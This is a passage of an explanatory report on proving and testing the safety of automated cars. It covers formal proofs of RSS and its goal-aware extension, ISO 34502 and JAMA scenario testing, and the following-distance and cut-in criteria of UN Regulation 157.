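The responsibility proof is looser. Rules 1 and 5, on hitting the car in front and avoiding avoidable crashes, follow from safety, and the other three don't arise on a single lane. Hasuo doesn't count this as a theorem in the strict sense, because the five rules are in everyday language. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translates them into a logic of obligations and shows how hard it is to make them exact. No car can meet the first rule if it is a duty to ensure that one never hits anyone from behind. Engineers can design for a weaker version, which drops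 the duty when the collision happens in every possible future. One translation of the right-of-way rule is also flawed, because it could oblige a car to force everyone else to give way.

Hasuo also proves that a car never collides if, at every moment, at least one rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while a rule's condition held. Since one rule at a time is enough, each rule has to protect the car from every vehicle in its situation, but the single-lane rule deals with only two vehicles. Somebody has to write and prove a rule for each of a huge number of situations. Hasuo responds that a rule, once proved, never has to be proved again, so the list only grows.

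### Reaching the hard shoulder

Plain RSS guarantees only that a car avoids collisions, which it could do by stopping in its lane and staying there. But a car may also need to reach a particular place, such as the hard shoulder, where it may have to stop before handing over control if its owner has not been watching the road. Suppose it is in lane 1 and the shoulder is beyond lane 2, where two other cars are driving. If it only keeps a safe distance from moment to moment, it may still be waiting for a gap when it passes the stopping place.

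*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS so that a rule guarantees both that the car stays safe and that it reaches its goal. It uses a program logic called dFHL, which adds differential equations describing motion to Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard way of proving facts about computer programs. A dFHL statement {A} α {B} : S means that if A is true when the car starts manoeuvre α, then the manoeuvre finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. A can be the RSS condition, α the response, B the goal and S the absence of collisions.

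*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which applies the logic to junctions, gives a rule for chaining manoeuvres: if α leads from A to B, and β leads from B to C, then α followed by β leads from A to C. One can therefore start at the goal and work backwards.

The stages for reaching the hard shoulder are getting ready to merge, changing to lane 2, changing to the shoulder and stopping at the target. The subject vehicle can merge in front of the nearer car in lane 2 or behind it. For example, using round numbers for the second option, the subject vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s with its front 2 m ahead of the other car's rear bumper, and the other car is travelling at 10 m/s. The subject vehicle drops back by braking at 4 m/s² to 6 m/s, and it needs 3 seconds for each lane change.

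1. Stopping from 6 m/s takes 4.5 m, so the target must be at least that far ahead when the car reaches the shoulder.
2. The change from lane 2 to the shoulder uses 18 m. The target must be 22.5 m ahead when it begins.
3. The change from lane 1 to lane 2 uses another 18 m, which makes 40.5 m. The other car must also be an RSS distance ahead, which at these speeds is 5 m.
4. Slowing to 6 m/s takes 2 seconds and 20 m, and the other car covers 20 m in the same time. The subject vehicle then needs 1.75 seconds, or 10.5 m, to fall back far enough.

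Merging behind is therefore possible if the target is at least 71 m away at the start. The published derivation uses symbols instead of numbers, covers both options, and also gives how long the car should cruise, brake or accelerate in each stage. The resulting rule's condition is that at least one option is still open, and its response is to carry out the stages of that option.

According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023), the proof shows that a car starting from any state that satisfies the derived condition comes to rest at the target on the shoulder and keeps the RSS distance to every car ahead of it on the way. The proof assumes that the other three cars in the scenario hold a constant speed within the legal limits, which is a strong assumption for motorway traffic. In step 3, for example, the 5 m gap is enough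 because the other car is assumed to continue at 10 m/s while the subject vehicle moves over.

Eberhart and colleagues deal with this by adding a fallback. If another car changes speed, the subject vehicle switches to plain RSS and gives up the guarantee of reaching the shoulder. They prove that it still won't hit any car ahead, assuming that no car closes in on it dangerously from behind and that the other cars' speeds stay within the legal range. They then put both rules around an arbitrary planner, which drives until one of the rules has to take over. For the combined system, they prove that if the other cars hold their speed, any run that ends will end at the target. They don't prove that every run ends, because control could pass back and forth forever, but a cap on the number of switches or a timer prevents this.

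In simulations with a prototype planner from Mazda, there were no collisions, and the subject vehicle reached the shoulder whenever the other cars didn't brake. In one run, a car in lane 2 braked while the subject vehicle was accelerating to merge. Plain RSS took over and braked, and the goal-aware rule then completed the merge as first planned. When the other car braked for longer, the subject vehicle merged behind it instead. In one scenario from Hasuo's talk *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2023), the planner alone cut in dangerously, the planner with plain RSS missed the shoulder, and the planner with the goal-aware rule merged behind and reached it. These runs illustrate the theorems but can't test the constant-speed assumption against real traffic.

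### Proofs that a computer has checked

Pen-and-paper proofs can contain mistakes, especially in complicated traffic situations. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every logical step is valid, and researchers were applying one to cars well before RSS. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists lane controllers for motorway traffic, by Loos and others, among the systems verified in KeYmaera, a prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes an adaptive cruise control model of this kind, in which the leader may choose any acceleration within its range, the follower checks for a safe distance before choosing its own, both cars move, and the cycle repeats.

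*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) verifies RSS itself in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the cycle repeats. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, the follower at b_r and the leader at b_f, the follower would stop behind the leader. The RSS distance is long enough for this to hold even after the worst permitted driving during the response time. The proper response then preserves the invariant, because braking at b_r or harder never moves the follower's stopping point forwards. The invariant also rules out a collision, because the follower can hit the leader only while it is the faster car, and a faster car with weaker brakes would stop beyond the leader, which contradicts the invariant.

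They proved the same for cars approaching head-on. They also proved that neither distance can be shortened, because with any smaller gap some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. Any safety margin in the RSS distance therefore comes from the values of the limits.

A proof about a model doesn't automatically cover a program, so Strauss and Mitsch also proved that their Python translation of the model adds no new behaviour, assuming the computer does arithmetic without rounding. They left out sideways motion because a car can change sideways direction without stopping, whereas it must stop before reversing. They also left out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to reason about.

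Other groups have used other tools. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, reports that part of the German overtaking rules has been formalised in the prover Isabelle/HOL. Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues verified a complete motion planner in 2018. Eberhart and colleagues comment that such work models the car in much finer detail, but seems to be less scalable and flexible as a result. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the hard-shoulder rule in the formal language Event-B, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the prover KeYmaera X to cars controlled by neural networks.

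### What the proofs take for granted

All these theorems depend on conditions, only some of which a car can check while it drives. Strauss and Mitsch generate a monitor from their proof to check those. At each control step, the monitor raises an alarm unless the measurements fit one of two cases that the model allows. In the first, the gap is safe and both cars are within their acceleration limits. In the second, the gap is too short, but the follower is braking at b_r or harder and the leader no harder than b_f. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for a step too long, and the monitor raised the alarm while the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

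| Assumption | Can the car check it while driving? |
|---|---|
| The gap is safe to begin with | Yes, this is the RSS condition |
| The leader brakes no harder than b_f | Only once the leader is already braking too hard |
| The car responds in time and achieves b_r | Only once it has failed to |
| Other cars hold their speed (goal-aware rule) | Yes, and the car falls back to plain RSS |
| Nobody closes in dangerously from behind (fallback proof) | Not part of the switching test |
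| Measured positions and speeds are correct | No, the monitor uses the same measurements |
| The car knows the course of its lane | No |

Measurement errors are the most awkward, because the car can break the rule without detecting it. If both cars appear to be travelling at 100 km/h, RSS requires the follower to keep 48.3 m. If the leader is really travelling at 90 km/h, the correct distance is 57.4 m, so the follower is 9 m too close. Hasuo points to work on rules that tolerate perception errors. *Certified Control* (2021) describes an independent check on one measurement. The main system must submit a certificate, made up of measured points, that the lane is clear for a minimum distance ahead, and a small monitor checks it. The monitor's code has been proved to meet its specification.

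RSS treats a curved lane as straight by measuring position along the lane and across it. This conversion works if the lane is no wider than half the radius of its tightest bend, so a 3.5 m lane needs a radius of at least 7 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this condition true of any practical road. The conversion also needs a correct map or a correct view of the lane markings.

The limits also have to be the same for everyone. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows that two cars can each be safe with the same reference car but unsafe with each other. Suppose cars follow one another at 30 m/s with gaps of 30 m, and the reference car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Cars A and B both respond in 0.9 seconds, but A brakes at 6 m/s² and B at 7.2 m/s². Either can drive ahead of or behind the reference car without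 a crash. But if A follows B and B makes an emergency stop, A hits B because it needs a gap of 39.5 m to stop in time.

RSS avoids this problem only if all manufacturers use the same b_f. If A's manufacturer assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² and B's lets B brake at 7.2 m/s², both cars can obey RSS as configured and still collide. IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions that a car's safety model must make about other road users. Li and colleagues point out that it prescribes no behaviour for the car itself and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together.

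## How does ISO 34502 test an automated driving system, and where does distance come in?

A proof shows that a car is safe if it drives as the model describes, but finding out how a real driving system behaves requires testing it in traffic situations. Testers can't try every possible situation, so they must choose which ones to try and decide what counts as a pass. ISO 34502 is a procedure for making those choices, not a driving rule. The text that ISO makes public contains no formula for a minimum gap and nothing for a car to check while it drives. The tests still use distances throughout, both as starting conditions and to separate a pass from a fail.

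### What the standard covers

The International Organization for Standardization published the first edition of ISO 34502 in November 2022, and that edition is still current (ISO, 2022). Japan proposed the standard. The work drew on SAKURA, a project that Japan's economy ministry ran to build a basis for evaluating automated driving, according to the ministry's press release *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (METI, 2022).

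ISO 34502 gives guidance for testing an ADS on limited-access highways, such as motorways, which vehicles can join and leave only at certain points. It does not cover misuse, cybersecurity, the interface between the car and its occupants, comfort or traffic flow.

Developers must apply ISO 34502 together with ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't pick out a pale lorry against a bright sky. ISO 34502 adds a detailed method for finding these hazards and testing for them. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken wire. To claim conformity with ISO 34502, a developer must meet every requirement or show that its objective is still achieved.

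The method depends on three definitions:

- A risk factor is a condition that makes harm more likely, more severe, or both.
- A critical scenario is one that includes at least one risk factor.
- A hazardous scenario is one in which harm occurs unless something other than the ADS prevents it.

A scenario can be critical regardless of which car is in it, but it is hazardous only for a system that can't handle it. Neither definition depends on distance. A car driving alone into low sun is in a critical scenario if the glare makes harm more likely, whereas under RSS a situation is dangerous only when another road user is too close.

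### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

The safety goal behind this kind of testing comes from WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations. Its 2019 framework document requires that automated vehicles cause no injuries or deaths in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA)'s *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) explains this phrase in detail and gives parameter ranges and test points that ISO's public text lacks. The JAMA framework and the ISO standard are closely related. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard as based on a joint effort by Japanese manufacturers.

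JAMA treats foreseeable and preventable as independent properties, which gives four kinds of event. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Event | What JAMA expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and preventable | The ADS avoids the accident | A slightly slower car pulls in 40 m ahead |
| Foreseeable, not preventable | The ADS reduces the harm | A car 40 km/h slower pulls in 5 m ahead |
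| Preventable, not foreseeable | Developers record the event and improve the ADS | A car rolls off a transporter far ahead |
| Neither | Society copes by other means, such as insurance | A car falls from a bridge just in front |

Only the first row is within JAMA's main evaluation, and a single accident there means that the system isn't safe enough. JAMA also leaves out anticipation. If a lorry ahead is carrying a load that looks likely to fall, a careful driver might drop back, but JAMA calls this a "pre-critical" condition and considers how systems handle it to be part of the competition between manufacturers. RSS has a similar limit, since it usually imposes no duty before the danger threshold is reached.

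### Setting the objective

Clauses 4.2 to 4.8 of ISO 34502 set out the process. Suppose, for example, that an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h in busy motorway traffic, and a car doing 30 km/h in the next lane moves in front of it.

Under clause 4.2, the developer first decides what the tests have to show. ISO describes two typical kinds of objective. One is a limit on how often a hazardous behaviour may occur. For instance, the system might have to drive for a set number of hours without any critical behaviour, or its sensors to misreport objects less than once in a set number of hours. The other is to match a reference model, for which ISO's example is a competent and careful human driver. The ADS must then be able to prevent any accident that driver could have prevented.

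The two objectives treat collisions in cut-ins differently. Suppose fewer than one cut-in in 1,000 may end in a collision. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a collision to be 95 percent confident that the car meets this limit, and those runs have to resemble the cut-ins the car will meet on the road. With a reference driver, the tester doesn't need to know how often each cut-in occurs. The car fails if it has a single collision that the reference driver would have avoided, but collisions that the reference driver couldn't have avoided don't count as failures, however many there are.

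Developers derive these objectives from regulations or from general principles for accepting risk. ISO names three such principles. The first is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The second, minimal endogenous mortality, requires that a new technology not noticeably raise the lowest natural death rate in the population. The third is a positive risk balance, which usually means that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving.

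Automated cars can satisfy the third principle and still fail against a reference driver. Suppose they have 50 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, but five of the 50 are in cut-ins where the reference driver would have avoided a crash. The overall balance is positive, but the system has failed the second kind of objective five times.

### Choosing the situations

Clause 4.3 covers the relevant scenario space, the range of situations to consider. METI's summary gives the speed of other vehicles as an example of what developers must put a range on. JAMA takes its ranges from recordings of real traffic, made with fixed cameras and instrumented cars. Its method for cut-ins has several steps:

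1. Pick out every event in which a slower vehicle within 100 m moves from the next lane into the recorded car's lane, with no other vehicle between them.
2. For each event, note both cars' speeds, the gap at the start and the highest sideways speed.
3. Work out how often each value occurs, and which values tend to go together. In JAMA's data, the speed difference depends on the faster car's speed and is related to the gap. The sideways speed has little to do with either.
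4. Multiply the probabilities of the independent parts to estimate how often any combination occurs.
5. Treat every combination above a chosen probability as reasonably foreseeable.

The result depends heavily on the last step. According to JAMA, statistics alone can't set the threshold, because it should also reflect considerations such as social acceptability. The ranges may also differ between countries. *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022) compares cut-ins in the two countries to help determine which parts of a safety standard can be the same everywhere.

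The next step, in clause 4.4, is to look for risk factors within this space. They fall into three groups that match the stages of driving: perceiving the surroundings, deciding what to do, and controlling the vehicle.

**Perception** factors keep the sensors from giving a correct picture. JAMA's examples include dirt, rain, glare and a badly aligned sensor. A large lorry also sends back a much stronger radar echo than a motorcycle beside it, so the radar may miss the motorcycle. If the motorcycle then cuts in, the car has less time to brake than the gap would normally allow.

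JAMA keeps the list manageable by grouping factors by their physical effect on each sensor. If two factors weaken a laser scanner's signal in the same way, a tester can use one to represent both, as long as the test conditions are at least as severe as those the system will meet.

**Traffic.** These factors come from the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles. As Reimann and colleagues set out, ISO 34502 combines three elements:

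- The road section is the main roadway, a merge zone or a departure zone.
- The subject vehicle keeps its lane or changes lane.
- The other vehicle cuts in, cuts out, drives dangerously fast behind the subject vehicle or drives dangerously slowly in front of it.

ISO 34502 combines three road sections, two subject-vehicle behaviours and four other-vehicle behaviours into 24 scenarios. Number 1 is a cut-in on the main roadway while the subject vehicle keeps its lane. Number 5 is the same cut-in while the subject vehicle changes lane, and number 9 is the same as number 1 but in a merge zone. Nearly all the scenarios involve two vehicles. The exception is the cut-out in number 2, where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. Testers can build more crowded situations from these scenarios.

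In **vehicle control** scenarios, the car perceives and decides correctly but can't move as planned because of wind, a pothole or a slippery surface. JAMA measures how difficult control is by the share of tyre grip in use. Up to 75 percent, the ADS must stay in control. Above that, JAMA regards control as difficult and expects the system to limit the harm.

JAMA's figures for grip show why this family matters for distance. In the sharpest curve that Japanese design rules normally allow at 100 km/h, a car uses 0.11 g to follow the road. Within the 75 percent limit, that leaves 0.45 g for braking on a dry surface and 0.12 g on a wet one. The follower in the RSS example needed 6 m/s², or about 0.61 g, more than either. A safe distance calculated with that braking rate would be too short in such a curve unless the car used more than 75 percent of its grip.

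### From a range to a single test

Clause 4.5 describes how to derive test scenarios that cover the scenario space, and clause 4.6 describes how to make them concrete and allocate them to test platforms. JAMA's corresponding terms are functional, logical and concrete scenarios. For example, "a slower car cuts in on a straight road" is a functional scenario. The logical scenario adds a range of values for each parameter, and the concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value so that it can be run in a simulator, on a test track or on a real road.

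JAMA's procedure for testing cars under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses these baseline ranges for cut-ins in simulation:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject vehicle's speed | 20 to 60 km/h, or up to its design maximum |
| How much slower the other vehicle is | 0 to 40 km/h |
| Gap when the cut-in starts | 0 to 60 m |
| Other vehicle's sideways speed | Up to 3 m/s |

Testing every gap to the nearest metre, at every sideways speed in steps of 0.1 m/s, would take 1,800 simulations for each pair of forward speeds. JAMA reduces the number by concentrating on the boundary between collisions that the reference driver can avoid and those it can't. Suppose that for the example's speeds, and a sideways speed of 1 m/s, this boundary is at 20 m. The tester then runs the cut-in from these starting gaps:

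- 20, 21 and 22 m, where an ADS slightly worse than the reference driver would collide.
- 30 and 50 m, to confirm that nothing unexpected happens further away.
- About 15 m, where even the reference driver would crash. The ADS may collide here, but it must not give up trying to avoid the collision.

JAMA varies the sideways speed in steps of 0.1 m/s near the boundary and 0.5 m/s elsewhere, which takes at most 108 simulations per pair of speeds. Using so few simulations relies on the ADS behaving smoothly between the test points. A system that failed only for gaps of around 40 m could pass all of them.

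ISO (2025) has since added a companion standard, ISO 34505, on turning a scenario into a full test case, which also specifies the objective, steps, platform and expected result.

### Running the tests and judging the results

Clause 4.7 sets requirements for running the tests. When the tests run in a simulator, the tester also has to know how far to trust it. JAMA's method measures the real car's behaviour, such as its braking, adjusts the simulator to match, and then runs the same scenarios in both. The real car must perform better, for instance by stopping further from the other vehicle than the simulated car. If the simulated car then passes, the real one should pass too.

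The simulated traffic in the UN Regulation 157 procedure is much simpler than real traffic. The road is straight and flat, with two lanes 3.5 m wide and good grip. The other car's sideways speed jumps instantly from zero to its set value, and its forward speed stays constant. The test therefore leaves out the reckless case that RSS uses to assign responsibility, in which a car cuts in and then brakes hard. JAMA's wider framework makes the test harder by adding perception or vehicle-control problems to the same traffic scenario, and the ADS must still avoid the collisions that a careful driver could avoid.

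Clause 4.8 combines the test results into an overall judgement. In JAMA's procedure, the ADS passes if it has no collisions in the preventable range. If it fails, according to METI, the developer reviews the system and repeats the process from the safety targets.

ISO 34502 also has two annexes on evaluation, which are guidance, not requirements. Annex I covers evaluating test scenarios by "behavioural safety assessment", and Annex J covers evaluating risk by positive risk balance. JAMA mentions behavioural safety assessment as one technique for a final check before release, when developers confirm that the car meets predefined criteria for its behaviour. Liu and colleagues use the same name for their tests of Autoware.

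### Where distance comes in

In the example cut-in, the other car starts 1.6 m to the side of the subject vehicle if both are 1.9 m wide and centred in their lanes. At 1 m/s sideways, it takes 1.6 seconds to reach the subject vehicle's path. If the subject vehicle doesn't brake, a starting gap of 20 m shrinks to 6.7 m in that time, leaving the cars 0.8 seconds from a collision. The test result therefore depends on how soon the ADS recognises the cut-in as well as on the starting gap.

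Under RSS, the same 20 m gap is too short. With the values used earlier, a car at 60 km/h needs 38.8 m behind one at 30 km/h, so the other driver has cut in dangerously and would be responsible for a crash. To pass the test, however, the ADS must avoid any collision that the reference driver could have avoided, whoever is responsible. The RSS distance is longer because it allows for the other car braking to a stop at any moment, whereas in JAMA's simulation that car continues at 30 km/h. The evasive rule in RSS makes the two approaches more alike, since it also requires a car to avoid a crash when it safely can.

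A test can also require a following distance without specifying one. In JAMA's deceleration scenario, both cars travel at the same speed until the one in front brakes at up to 1 g. The scenario's parameter ranges don't include a starting gap, so the subject vehicle chooses its own. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the reference driver, who follows two seconds behind, avoids every collision, so the ADS must too.

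Suppose the ADS responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 60 km/h, the stopping condition requires a gap of 11.5 m to avoid a leader braking at 1 g, and the ADS will fail the test if it follows any closer. That gap is a headway of only 0.7 seconds, but the test would create no incentive to leave more. At higher speeds, Germany fines human drivers for headways below 0.9 seconds.

Distance measures can also help testers decide which scenarios deserve attention. de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, include time headway and time to collision among the measures of how critical a scenario is, but warn that such measures don't establish the safety of a whole system. In Reimann and colleagues' logical version of the 24 scenarios, a cut-in counts as a disturbance only if it breaks the RSS distance. They chose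 this criterion themselves and note that another measure, such as time to collision, would also work.

### What the approach gains and what it misses

The main advantage of starting from traffic situations is that the analysis hardly depends on how a particular car works. According to ISO, regulators can use the analysis, and developers can reuse its results for another system if the relevant scenario space is the same. The exact values that make a scenario hardest can still differ between systems, because they depend on details such as sensor placement.

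The alternative, driving until the statistics are convincing, takes an impractical number of miles, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued. JAMA cites an estimate that showing safety with 95 percent confidence would take 11 billion miles. Manufacturers also tend to keep the results confidential, and even a very long drive may never include the situation that causes the next crash.

METI claims that the method "derives scenarios without omission". JAMA tested its own list against accident records, and the results vary with the data:

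| Accident data | What JAMA's scenarios cover |
|---|---|
| German motorways, 7,567 accidents | 6,787 accidents, about 90 percent |
| US crash types on limited-access highways | 6 of 16 types |
| Japanese accidents between vehicles, 2018–2019 | 99.89 percent of accident scenes |

Of the remaining German accidents, 49 involved road features missing from the Japanese design rules. The other 731 included wrong-way driving, cars parked illegally on the hard shoulder, obstacles and animals. JAMA attributes most of the missing US accident types to illegal behaviour or unpreventable events. But a wrong-way driver on a motorway is foreseeable, and an automated car could sometimes avoid one.

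The Japanese figure is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most impressive. JAMA left out accidents that involved only one vehicle, and the scenes it counted as not covered were those whose records lacked detail. The figure mostly shows that nearly every recorded crash between two vehicles fits somewhere in the grid. It doesn't show whether the tests for that scenario would include a cut-in as fast or as close as the one in the crash, which depends on the parameter ranges.

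Reimann and colleagues checked seven of the 24 ISO scenarios against drone recordings of ordinary traffic on German motorways. They left out the merge and departure scenarios because the recordings show only main roadways, and the three-vehicle cut-out because their program handles only two cars. When they read the scenario descriptions strictly, many cases in which two vehicles came dangerously close matched none of the seven. ISO uses "acceleration" and "deceleration" to mean that the other vehicle is faster or slower than the subject vehicle, so a car ahead that is braking but still slightly faster doesn't count as decelerating. When the researchers included vehicles that were speeding up, slowing down or partly alongside, the scenarios matched more than 96 percent of the cases. The gaps came more from the wording than from the grid itself, and a tester who followed the wording literally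 could miss them.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) separates two sources of unknown critical scenarios: unknown factors, and unknown combinations of known ones. ISO 34502 is better suited to the second, since a tester can combine and vary the factors on its list. It includes an annex on constrained random testing for this. The list can't include factors nobody has thought of, so developers have to rely on road experience to find them. JAMA's framework includes collecting incidents after release and adding them to the scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues note that researchers have no common definition of completeness, so there is no agreed way to tell when the list is finished.

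ISO 34502 is also restricted to limited-access highways, while driverless taxis work mostly in cities. JAMA has extended its own grid to ordinary roads. The grid now has 58 scenarios between vehicles, including 18 at intersections, and eight with pedestrians. A cut-in on a straight road is number 4 in this grid, so the scenario numbers in the two documents don't match.

ISO 34502 also deliberately leaves out faults inside the car. It accounts for general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not for the errors of a particular image classifier or for random hardware failures. Developers have to look for those by starting from the system itself, using ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. A car could pass every cut-in on the list and still fail on the road because its software mistakes a particular kind of trailer for open sky.

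## Which collisions must an automated car be able to avoid?

The result of testing an ADS against a reference driver depends on how good that driver is. If the simulated driver reacts slowly, many crashes count as unpreventable, and the ADS is allowed to have them too. UN regulators have set numerical values for the driver for one kind of system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car holds its lane at up to 130 km/h for long periods without further input from the driver. The system may run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. It must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The second requirement is close to the fifth rule of RSS. According to the United Nations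 treaty register, the regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties.

Every approved system must keep a minimum distance, stop behind a stationary vehicle, and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. It must also avoid certain cut-ins and, at up to 60 km/h, a pedestrian who walks across in plain view. An annex describes two simulated drivers as guidance for deciding which cut-ins, cut-outs and hard-braking cases are preventable. Even if a crash falls outside all these conditions, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

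### The minimum following distance

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets the gap as a time headway that grows with speed. From 10 km/h, this headway must be at least one second plus 0.01 seconds for each km/h of speed. The last column of the table gives the RSS distance for two cars travelling at the same speed, using the example values from earlier.

| Speed | Headway for cars and vans | Gap for cars and vans | Gap for buses and lorries | RSS distance |
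|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 8.9 m | 8.4 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 22.2 m | 16.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 30.6 m | 20.9 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 40.0 m | 25.8 m |

The close match with RSS depends on the example values, but it shows that a headway that rises with speed can replace a braking calculation over a limited range.

The table also prevents a quick-reacting ADS from following at 0.7 seconds, which the test procedure described earlier would allow. At 60 km/h the regulation's minimum is 1.6 seconds. If the leader then brakes at 1 g, it stops in 14.2 m, and the follower has 40.8 m to stop, including the initial gap. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 23.1 m of that, so the follower can take just over a second to respond.

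The table applies only up to 60 km/h. At higher speeds, including those of most motorway traffic, the regulation has no figure of its own and uses the minimum distances of the country where the car is driving. The German statute gives no figure either.

If another driver's manoeuvre makes the gap too short, the system must restore it at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless the situation becomes an emergency. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash. RSS is stricter once a following gap is too short, because its proper response in the example requires braking at 6 m/s² or more whether or not the leader is braking.

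### Deriving the cut-in criterion

For a car that moves into the lane ahead, the regulation uses time to collision (TTC). The system must avoid a crash if

TTC > w/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where w is the closing speed. The measurement takes place when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The derivation is the braking calculation again, with a different assumption about the car in front:

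1. The other car keeps its speed, so the subject vehicle has to slow only to that speed and not to a standstill.
2. During a delay t, the subject vehicle continues to close at w and uses up w·t of the gap.
3. It then brakes at b. While the closing speed falls to zero, it uses up another w²/(2b).
4. The cars don't touch if the gap is longer than w·t + w²/(2b).
5. Dividing both sides by w turns the gap into a TTC and gives TTC > t + w/(2b).

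Setting the deceleration b to 6 m/s² and the delay t to 0.35 seconds gives the criterion. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) discusses a draft European rule with the same structure. Its delay is the reaction time plus half the time the brakes take to build up to full force, because a car whose braking rises evenly travels about as far as one that waits for half that time and then brakes fully. A car that starts to brake after 0.1 seconds and reaches 6 m/s² half a second later has a delay of 0.35 seconds.

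No person could react that quickly to a surprise. The criterion applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measuring point, which gives the system time to recognise the cut-in.

| Closing speed | TTC above which the system must avoid a crash | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
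| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m |

These gaps are short because the first step assumes that the other car doesn't brake after it has moved over. Elli and Weast, who both worked for Intel and argue for RSS, derive a threshold for the case where it does. If both cars brake at b and the delay is zero, the required gap is (v_r² − v_f²)/(2b). Dividing by the closing speed gives a TTC of (v_r + v_f)/(2b), whereas the UN criterion uses the difference of the speeds instead of the sum. For a car at 60 km/h behind one at 30 km/h, this gives 2.1 seconds instead of 0.7, before any allowance for delay. Elli and Weast then add the response time, which is correct only if the leader holds its speed until the follower responds.

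Elli and Weast also object to the 0.3 m measuring point, which the European draft shared, as arbitrary. They argue that an ADS could recognise many cut-ins earlier from the other car's sideways speed. The visibility condition also leaves out quick cut-ins. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, moves 1.1 m sideways before it reaches the measuring point. If it moves sideways faster than about 1.5 m/s, it gets there in less than 0.72 seconds and the criterion doesn't apply. The simulations in JAMA's procedure go up to 3 m/s, so testers need a reference driver for the faster half of that range.

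### When the automated car changes lane

Some lane-keeping systems can also change lanes, in which case the automated car is the one cutting in. Under the regulation, it must not force a faster vehicle approaching in the target lane to brake harder than 3 m/s², assuming that vehicle starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated car begins to cross the line. The gap must also never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. The 0.4-second delay becomes 1.4 seconds if the approaching driver could not see the automated car moving sideways for at least a full second before it began to cross.

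Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the approaching car at 130 km/h. The approaching car gains 3.3 m on the automated car during the 0.4-second delay and another 11.6 m while it brakes. With 27.8 m for the one-second gap, the total is 42.7 m, or 51 m with the longer delay.

If the vehicle behind is no faster than the automated car, the system only has to leave it one second of headway. At 100 km/h that is 27.8 m, while RSS requires 48.3 m in the example. The driver behind, who did not cause the short gap, is then only just above the 0.9 seconds at which German fines begin.

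The one-second minimum avoids a flaw in the European draft, which required a time to collision (TTC) of at least four seconds at the end of a lane change. As Elli and Weast point out, that rule requires no gap when both cars travel at the same speed. If a car changed lane at 20 km/h in front of one travelling at 50 km/h, the rule would require a gap of 33 m.

### The careful and competent driver, step by step

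The first of the two simulated drivers comes from Japan. Testers often call it the careful and competent driver model. It can only brake, and it does so in this order when another car cuts in:

1. **Noticing.** Drivers wander a little within their lane, so the simulated driver ignores a car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. **Judging the risk.** This takes 0.4 seconds. The driver sees a danger only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
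3. **Moving to the brake.** Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts. In de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, whose simulation uses a slightly shorter delay, the driver first releases the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s².
4. **Braking.** The deceleration climbs to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², in 0.6 seconds. That is a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 12.65 m/s³. The driver then holds it.

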